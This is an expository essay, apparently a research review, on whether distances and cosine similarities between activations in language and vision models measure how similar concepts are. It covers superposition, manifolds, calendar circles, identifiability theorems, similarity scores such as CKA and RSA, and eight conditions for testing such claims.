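Researchers trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Suppose that the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.8, that its dot product with the vector for "December" is 0.4, and that the network subtracts 0.2 from the total. If both words are present, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1, the correct value. If only "December" is present, the reading is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, slightly above the correct value of 0. The overlap therefore helps when the two words appear together.

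This arrangement produced both kinds of structure found in language models. The months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. With 200 dimensions, words clustered into groups such as sports terms and personal names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* had noted that correlated features sometimes merge, but its main experiments used features that occurred independently.

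On this explanation, the cosine similarity between two directions partly reflects how often the concepts appear together, even if they are as different as Christmas and a month. The similarity also depends on how many dimensions the network has. As Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months moved to right angles with one another while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order. A researcher who compared cosine similarities at that size would wrongly conclude that January and February are less closely related than II and III.

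A circle of months can result from word statistics alone, but some structure arises because the network needs it for its task. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities appeared together equally often. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout fitted on some cities located the others almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Removing the coordinate dimensions reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent, while keeping only those dimensions left it at 93 per cent.

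### Distance along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) sets out conditions under which distance between activations would match distance between concepts. It gives each feature a range of values as well as a strength. When a text mentions a colour, for example, the feature's value is a particular hue, and there is a distance between any two hues.

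They assume that every value has its own direction and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The directions for successive years then trace a curve, and those for hues trace a closed loop. This preserves the order of the values, but equal periods of time could still occupy different lengths of the curve.

To rule this out, they add the assumption that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the concept distance d. For small d, it is then approximately

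cos = 1 − cd²,

where c is a positive constant. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, which here is 2cd². The distance is therefore √(2c) × d, so every small step in the concept corresponds to a proportional step in activation space. Adding up the small steps, as Riemann did, makes the length of any path along the curve √(2c) times the length of the corresponding path through the concept's values.

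The match holds for distance measured along the curve, not for straight-line distance. If the years from 1900 to 2000 were evenly spaced along a semicircle, 2000 would be twice as far from 1900 as 1950 is when measured along the curve, but only 1.41 times as far in a straight line. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend such curves through extra dimensions because the next layer can then compute more functions of the value with a weighted sum. They conclude that cosine similarity can measure concept distance between nearby values, even if it is misleading for distant ones.

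The researchers tested the account by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between vectors along these links. For dates of the year, the route lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. The evidence for colours was weaker. In both cases the researchers first had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, and they doubt that the discarded dimensions were mostly noise. The account therefore does not support using cosine similarities between complete vectors.

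The years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the lengths of the routes between them were not proportional to the number of years. The lengths became nearly proportional to time, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time as log(2019 − year), counting back from the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but the researchers adopted this scale after the ordinary one had failed to fit, so the good fit is not an independent test.

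### Testing the account on the week

The week is awkward for any measure of distance because Sunday has to be near both Saturday and Monday. On a line that starts with Monday, Sunday is the farthest day from Monday. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. Measured from the centre, their cosine similarity is 0.62, compared with −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart.

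Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activation vectors for each day of the week over many sentences and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. The shortest of the 360 possible routes always followed calendar order. The distances therefore match the order of the week, including the return from Sunday to Monday. In Llama, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart.

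The claim about path lengths is harder to apply because a path needs intermediate values, and the seven days have none unless positions between them also mean something. Engels and colleagues proposed that these positions represent time of day, because "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving Llama's activation halfway to the next day changed its predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

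The positions between days did not represent uncertainty either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed roughly in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. Activations in later layers changed little when the early activation was near a day and quickly when it was between days, which suggests seven separate states. They acknowledge that this kind of sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses, and that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently. The newest of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

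Modell and colleagues' account therefore still holds for the distances between neighbouring days, but the arcs between those days probably don't pass through intermediate meanings. A smooth curve through a few activation vectors is not evidence that the model uses the points between them.

Gupta and colleagues found a more practical problem in ordinary web text. In units of the circle's radius, the vectors for one day were scattered by about 0.65, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When they made seven versions of each text, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23. Without such a correction, the distance between "Monday" in one text and "Tuesday" in another depends heavily on the texts.

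### Analogies and dominant dimensions

If a model represented each relation between words as a fixed step in activation space, the step from "man" to "woman" would be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and the four words would form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such parallelograms among the dictionary directions for Gemma-2-2b and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for words with known relations, and most candidate shapes were still far from parallelograms.

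One reason was a dimension that mainly represented word length. The names Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern have 7, 6, 11 and 4 letters. Suppose one dimension separates countries from capitals by 5 units and another records the number of letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (5, −1) and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (5, −7). Their cosine similarity is only 0.73, although the steps would be identical without the length dimension.

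Li and colleagues removed distracting dimensions using linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known groups while keeping each group's members close together. This greatly improved the parallelograms. But the method used the known relations to decide which dimensions to keep, much as Muttenthaler and colleagues used human answers to reweight image networks. The activations contained consistent relations between words, but a researcher could not have seen them in the raw distances.

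Dominant dimensions can also make unrelated inputs look alike. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first dimension it is 0. *All Bark and No Bite* reports a few dominant dimensions that distort cosine similarity in this way. Even the calendar circles usually appeared only in the dimensions with the second and third most variation. The dimension with the most variation represented how strongly the features were active in Engels and colleagues' plots, and mostly the hour in Gupta and colleagues' sentences with clock times.

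### Opposites and unrelated features

A test on 20 pairs of opposites in Gemma-2-2b, such as "happy" and "sad", found that their dictionary directions were not opposite and had an average cosine similarity close to that of random pairs. Opposite directions also did not usually have opposite meanings. For example, in one pair with a cosine similarity of −0.99, one direction stood for the word "Great" in titles and the other for questions about converting measurements. Similar directions could also have seemingly unrelated meanings. The closest pair in one layer, with a similarity of 0.92, stood for weather and for scientific terminology. These comparisons rely on short descriptions of what each feature does, some of which may be wrong.

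The model's answers to "How are you?" were consistent with this result. Subtracting the "happy" direction from its activations made 2 of 20 answers sadder, while 15 stayed neutral, and adding the "sad" direction made 8 of 20 sadder. The test was small and another language model judged the answers, but it suggests that "sad" is more than the absence or reverse of "happy".

Feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so "happy" and "sad" need separate directions. If co-occurrence determines where directions go, there is also little reason to expect opposites to point away from each other, because people often write about happiness and sadness in the same passages. Features that rarely occur together are better candidates for opposite directions. In some of Prieto and colleagues' small networks, two features shared one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and a ReLU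 removed the negative values.

### Hierarchies and nonsense concepts

Some geometric patterns that seem meaningful also appear when researchers run the same analysis on nonsense. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that a language model represents levels of a hierarchy at right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Categories at the same level formed the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. They measured the angles after transforming the space with what they call a causal inner product.

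Critics repeated the analysis with five categories of random words and found the same right angles and simplices. The number of dimensions could explain this, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and any few of them form a simplex. They also reported a right angle when comparing sadness and joy, where they had expected opposite directions.

Park's group replied that the plot for sadness and joy had left out the vector for joy. When they included it, sadness and joy had a cosine similarity of 0.22, and sadness had a similarity of 0.68 to the difference between the two, so neither pair was perpendicular. They also added several baselines. Pairing each concept with a random parent removed the right angles, so the large number of dimensions alone could not explain them. Shuffling the word vectors did not remove them, apparently because the word list for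 a parent still contained all the words for its child. When the group estimated parents and children from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real hierarchies.

The added baselines answer the criticism of the right angles, but not of the simplices. A simplex alone is no evidence that concepts are related, since random words produce one too. The group defended the simplices by arguing that their method gives each concept vector a definite length, so words should gather at the corners. In practice, the words were somewhat scattered.

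### The same features in different arrangements

Superposition also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose two networks store the features "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" in two dimensions. In network A, the directions are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "wolf" and (0, 1) for "teapot". Network B swaps the directions for "wolf" and "teapot". If only one feature is active at a time, a later layer in either network can identify it by finding the direction that has the largest dot product with the activation. Both networks therefore hold the same information, but the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "wolf" in A and "teapot" in B.

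Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how much this affects similarity scores. Let G be the table of dot products between every pair of feature directions in a network. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and a large number of inputs, linear CKA and a version of RSA based on dot products both approach

Σ(Gᴬ × Gᴮ) / √[Σ(Gᴬ)² × Σ(Gᴮ)²],

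where each sum covers all the entries in the tables. For the two networks above, this gives 3.72/5, or about 0.74, although they have exactly the same features.

The effect can be much larger. If two networks each assign random directions to the same n features in m dimensions, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.09 for 5,000 features in 500 dimensions. But if only ten features are active at once, around 60 dimensions, multiplied by a constant, are enough to recover them all, according to the theory of compressed sensing. The score can therefore be close to zero without any loss of information. In simulations, pairs of heavily compressed networks with identical features sometimes scored lower than pairs of less compressed networks that shared only some features.

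Liu and colleagues accept that random, independent directions are the worst case. If Prieto and colleagues are right about co-occurrence, models trained on similar text should arrange many features in much the same way, so superposition should lower their similarity scores less. Superposition does have some effect in real networks. When Liu and colleagues compared pretrained vision and language models using features from sparse autoencoders, the models were more similar than their raw activations had suggested. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon and Klindt, 2025) had found the same in toy models, using scores that match or predict individual units.

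The lower score is a misleading measure of which features two networks share, but it reflects a real difference in how the networks arrange those features.

### Matching features before comparing distances

Researchers can separate these two questions by first identifying which features correspond and then comparing how they are arranged. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from two models if they were active on the same words, then compared the arrangement of the paired directions using RSA and SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that discards directions with little variance.

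When features from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were compared, SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA gave only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both results are far above chance. SVCCA allows a linear transformation to align the two sets of features, whereas RSA compares the distances between features in each model. The models' features therefore have much in common after a suitable linear transformation, but the distances between features in one model only weakly match those in the other.

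The comparison also covers only the features that were easiest to match. Lan and colleagues excluded features for punctuation and spaces, and kept a pair only if its two features shared at least one of the words that activated them most. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs. Some SVCCA scores within particular topics were high, such as 0.83 for 24 emotion features in two small Pythia models. The score for country features in two Gemma models was 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairing (p = 0.07).

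*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers may mean when they say models share concepts. Translation means that one model's features can be used to reconstruct the other's activations. Concept consistency means that the features correspond one to one. In theory, each guarantees the other under certain conditions. To test this in practice, Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models and rewarded different kinds of agreement.

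| What training rewarded, besides accurate reconstruction | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation for each image | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency for each image | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, for each image | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, but only for the overall distributions | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both for the distributions, and for 1 image in 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

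Neither kind of agreement reliably produced the other, so a researcher who can translate accurately between two models cannot assume that both represent the world with the same concepts. People also found it easier to match features across models when the combined score was high, so the score measures something people can recognise.

Matching the overall distributions failed because a distribution does not show which image produced which activation, just as distances alone could not identify five evenly spaced colours. Knowing the correct match for one image in a hundred removed most of the ambiguity.

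## Conditions for reading concept similarity from activations

Training rewards a network for its outputs, so it constrains the distances between activations only indirectly. The last step of a language model shows how much freedom this leaves. The model turns the text so far into an activation vector u, and it stores a vector v for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The dot product u·v is the token's score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities:

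p(token) = exp(u·v) / (the sum of exp(u·v′) over all tokens v′).

Every probability stays the same if we replace every u with Au and every v with A⁻ᵀv, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of its transpose. This is because the dot products don't change: (Au)·(A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀv = u·v.

Suppose two texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.71, and a token has the vector (3, 2). The token's logits after the two texts are the dot products, 3 and 5. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten for the texts and divide it by ten for the token, the text vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the token vector becomes (3, 0.2). The logits are still 3 and 5, but the texts' cosine similarity falls to 0.10. If we instead divide the texts' second coordinate by ten and multiply the token's by ten, the logits again stay the same, but the cosine similarity rises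 to 0.995. The same outputs are therefore compatible with cosine similarities that suggest the texts are almost unrelated or almost identical.

### What identical outputs guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two models of this kind with identical outputs can differ only by such a linear map. Because their outputs are identical, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, (v₁ − v₂)·u, is the same in both models. If u has 768 entries, 768 suitable pairs of tokens give 768 equations, and solving them gives the linear map from one model's text vectors to the other's. The equations must be independent, which requires at least one more token than u has entries, and GPT-2 easily has enough with about 50,000.

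If one activation vector is halfway between two others, the corresponding vector is also halfway in every equivalent model. A linear readout can also recover the same information from all of these models. However, cosines, lengths and nearest neighbours can differ between them. Colour matching leaves the same kind of freedom in choosing colour coordinates.

Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After linear alignment, the models' last layers correlated with each other much more strongly than their earlier layers did, as the theorem would suggest. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training and vectors with the same number of entries, which the four models don't have. It also covers only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the analysis to inner layers, where the guarantee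 depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances.

How much activations can change without affecting what a network computes also depends on where they are in the network. A transformer's attention mechanism uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to decide how much one token should draw on another. Stretching the queries along some directions and compensating in the keys preserves these dot products but changes the angles between queries, so those angles depend on the particular weights even when the model computes the same function. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* and argue that a claim about a model has to hold for every set of weights that computes the same function.

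### Nearly identical outputs guarantee less

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar activations. They compared outputs using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. They built pairs of classifiers that arranged the classes differently, then increased the length of the class vectors from 3 to 18, which made both classifiers more confident. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their activations never rose above 0.001.

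This can happen because a confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class. Its ranking of the remaining classes has almost no effect on the KL divergence but a large effect on the geometry.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with only two numbers in each activation vector, arranged the classes differently despite almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18). One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. A researcher who inferred similarity from neighbours would conclude from the second network that trucks are like horses. Two dimensions leave little room for a sensible arrangement, and in a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations.

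Matching the logits gives a stronger guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits are close enough, their activations are close to being linear transformations of each other. They tested this on pictures of birds using distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. A linear readout of the teacher's activations identified attributes such as crest colour with 92 per cent accuracy. For students trained to minimise KL divergence, the readout's accuracy was 6 per cent, barely above the 3 per cent expected from guessing, even though these students named the birds slightly more accurately than the teacher did. For students trained to match the logits, the readout's accuracy was 72 or 75 per cent, depending on the version. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the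 experiment with language models.

### When training fixes the cosines

Some training methods prevent the activation space from being stretched freely. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived this exactly for simple recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These systems give each user and item a vector, and use the dot product of the two vectors to predict whether the user will choose the item.

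If training penalises only the size of the product of the user and item embedding tables, stretching an axis for users and shrinking it by the same factor for items doesn't change the loss, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In a system with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero. If training penalises the two tables separately, the solution is unique except for rotation, so the cosines are unique too. Small weights similarly determine the geometry of deep linear networks. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

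*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training rather than from cosine similarity. It proves that the axes can no longer be freely rescaled if training keeps every vector at length 1. This makes the angles between vectors reproducible, but whether they match people's concepts still depends on the training objective.

### The causal inner product

Researchers can also measure angles with a rule that cancels any stretch, such as Park, Choe and Veitch's causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as subtracting a constant vector from every token vector, multiplying the result by a matrix A, and multiplying every text vector by the inverse transpose of A. Any choice of A leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the choice needs some other justification. Park and colleagues want concepts that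 can vary independently, such as gender (male or female) and language (English or French), to be at right angles. In practice, they choose A so that the token vectors for the whole vocabulary vary equally in every direction.

In the example with two texts, suppose the token vectors originally varied equally along both axes. After the text vectors are stretched tenfold along the second axis, the token vectors vary only a tenth as much along it. Rescaling that axis so the token vectors vary equally again divides the texts' second coordinates by ten, which returns the texts to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and their cosine similarity to 0.71.

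The result depends on the vocabulary, and a rare fragment counts as much as a common word. The method also magnifies directions in which tokens hardly differ, some of which may be noise. Above all, it assumes that independence should correspond to a right angle, and a model's outputs cannot confirm that people judge similarity this way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) cautiously describes the proposal as an attempt to define an inner product that captures meaning.

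### What similarity scores imply about readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) examine what existing similarity scores show about the information available to later layers. They assign each input a target number and fit a linear readout in each network to predict it. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products. Averaged over random targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this sum is exactly linear CKA if the readouts are fitted with a penalty only on the size of their weights. If the penalty is on the readouts' activity instead, it is the average squared correlation from CCA.

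A high CKA score therefore means that linear readouts of the two networks would behave similarly on an average task. But the proof defines an average task as one whose targets for different inputs are uncorrelated, so the target for one dog gives no information about the target for another. Targets for a concept such as "dog" don't fit this definition because every dog has the same target.

The readouts behind CKA also produce stronger outputs for features with more variance. In the small network that represented life with an amplitude of 10 and danger with an amplitude of 1, the readout for life would produce an output 100 times as strong as the readout for danger. Danger therefore barely affected CKA, even though a readout without the penalty could recover it perfectly.

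Harvey and colleagues suggest using a fixed target to test a specific hypothesis. For example, a researcher interested in danger could compare only the two networks' readouts for danger. Their formula also allows correlated targets, so in principle a researcher could favour targets that treat similar concepts alike. They prove that if two networks have a small Procrustes distance after suitable normalisation, their readouts must be similar on average. Similar average readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only if the differences between the networks' similarity matrices are confined to a few dimensions. All these results concern linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers for later work.

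### Eight conditions and how to test them

A network's outputs alone don't determine the distances between its activations, so a researcher who treats activation distance as concept distance needs further evidence. Each condition below rules out a different error.

1. The claim specifies the respect in which concepts are similar. A distance combines every difference between two activation vectors, whether or not it matters for the question. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* that the activations of two image classifiers differed between Indian and Turkish street scenes but hardly at all between sleeping and standing cats. A researcher could not use that measure to study posture. To test this condition, write down the expected concept similarity structure, including any instructions to raters, before measuring the activations. Then check that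 it fits better than structures based on other respects.

2. The distance rule has a justification. A test is to stretch the layer's activations, cancel the stretch in the next layer and recalculate the distances. If the conclusion changes, the researcher needs a reason to prefer the original version, such as training that kept every vector at length 1. Comparing several rules is an easier but weaker check. Ponde and colleagues found cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars by Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread within each class. With only three concepts, however, a random arrangement would make cats and dogs the closest pair one time in three.

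3. The stimuli separate rival features. Otherwise a network that responds to a marked pixel can pass for one that recognises objects. The researcher can calculate a dissimilarity matrix for each rival property in advance and change the stimuli until the matrices differ. Ponde and colleagues compared the average cosine distance between two topics with the average distance within each topic. In the language model GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare but only 1.01 for hateful and other tweets, where 1 means no separation. They attribute the drop to the ambiguity of hate speech. But all the tweets came from one collection, while the academic sentences may also have differed in source and style.

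4. The relevant features have comparable variance. If they don't, the distances mostly reflect the feature with the largest amplitude. The test is to estimate each feature's share of the variance, rescale the features to equal variance and see whether the nearest concepts change. This requires knowing the features, and it can magnify noise, so the result should also hold on new inputs. Weights learned from human judgements are an alternative, but they add information that the raw distances lack.

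5. The agreement exceeds a suitable chance baseline. Wide layers can produce high CKA scores between unrelated networks, so the whole analysis should be repeated with shuffled labels. Ponde and colleagues did this 1,000 times to test whether activations for hateful tweets varied in a different pattern from those for other tweets. The difference was significant in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not in BERT (p = 0.13). Running the same analysis on the raw inputs and on an untrained network also shows how much of the agreement comes from training.

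6. The claim is limited to the scale that the evidence covers. Activation distances may match concept distances among close neighbours but not among distant concepts, as happens with colour metrics and with years along a curve. A researcher can test this by scoring near and far pairs separately. For neighbour scores, both the number of neighbours and the size of the collection should vary.

7. The result is stable under new inputs. Ponde and colleagues found that activation patterns were much less consistent for microscope images and for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, than for cats, dogs and cars, which the classifiers had learned to name. Microscope images may simply be more varied, but the result still shows that a pattern found for familiar classes may not extend to others. The test is to repeat the measurement with new concepts and images from another source, without refitting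 any learned weights. Repeating it on a network trained from different starting weights would also expose accidents such as the truck's changing neighbours.

8. An intervention shows that the network uses the distances. The researcher moves an activation from one concept towards another, checks whether the effect on the output follows the distances, and compares it with equally large moves in other directions. Removing red from small autoencoders passed a test of this kind. The choice of direction matters, because a difference between activations and a readout's weights respond to a stretch in opposite ways, as Yao and colleagues explain. Suppose both are (1, 1). After a tenfold stretch of the second axis, the difference is (1, 10) but the weights are (1, 0.1), and the cosine similarity between them has fallen from 1 to 0.20. This may help explain why classifier directions so often failed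 to change the colours that vision-language models reported, while averaged activations succeeded.

### Comparisons that ask for less than a metric

If these tests do not support interpreting the sizes of distances, comparing their rank order may still answer the question. Rank order stays the same when every distance is compressed by the same increasing function, but it cannot be used to compare sums or ratios of distances.

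Nearest-neighbour comparisons also ignore the order of everything outside a short list. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) suggest that if nearly identical probabilities do guarantee some similarity in activations, it is probably not linear, and they point to the agreement on neighbours that Huh and colleagues found. But trucks have different neighbours in different networks of Nielsen and colleagues' own, so such agreement is not automatic.

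Topological RSA is a compromise between neighbour lists and full distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) propose it in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* and argue that very small distances are mostly noise and very large ones matter little. Once a network can tell two inputs apart perfectly, moving them farther apart doesn't help. Two inputs can also be far apart in many ways in a high-dimensional space, so large distances may vary between networks for no functional reason.

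The method sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replaces each distance d with

- 0 if d is at most l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

With thresholds of 2 and 6, distances of 1, 4, 9 and 30 become 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The researcher then compares the new matrices as in ordinary RSA. In their experiments, Lin and Kriegeskorte converted the distances to ranks before applying the thresholds, so that they could use the same thresholds for systems with different units.

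The new values no longer form a metric. For points at 0, 2 and 4 on a line, the distances from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 both become 0, but the distance from 0 to 4 becomes 0.5, which breaks the triangle inequality. Different concepts can also have a distance of 0, which a metric does not allow.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who had seen 62 images. They tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person from the other people's matrices. Versions close to a simple neighbour graph did about as well as versions close to full distances (p = 0.43), but versions that registered only the closest pairs did significantly worse. The middle third of the distances was enough for the best performance. Much of the geometry is therefore unnecessary for recognising a brain region, which is an easier task than measuring how similar two concepts are.

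They also describe a version that measures distance along the shortest routes through links between neighbours, as Modell and colleagues did for dates and years. For 40 points along a figure of eight, the ordinary distances are almost the same whether the two strands cross in the middle or just miss each other, but the crossing creates shortcuts that change many of the routes. A weakness of this version is that a false link created by noise can also change many routes.

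Ranks, neighbours and thresholds all depend on distances, so stretching the activation space unevenly can change them. Stretching doesn't affect affine comparisons, such as finding a midpoint. But they don't let us compare distances in different directions, which researchers usually need to do to say that a dog is more like a wolf than like a teapot.
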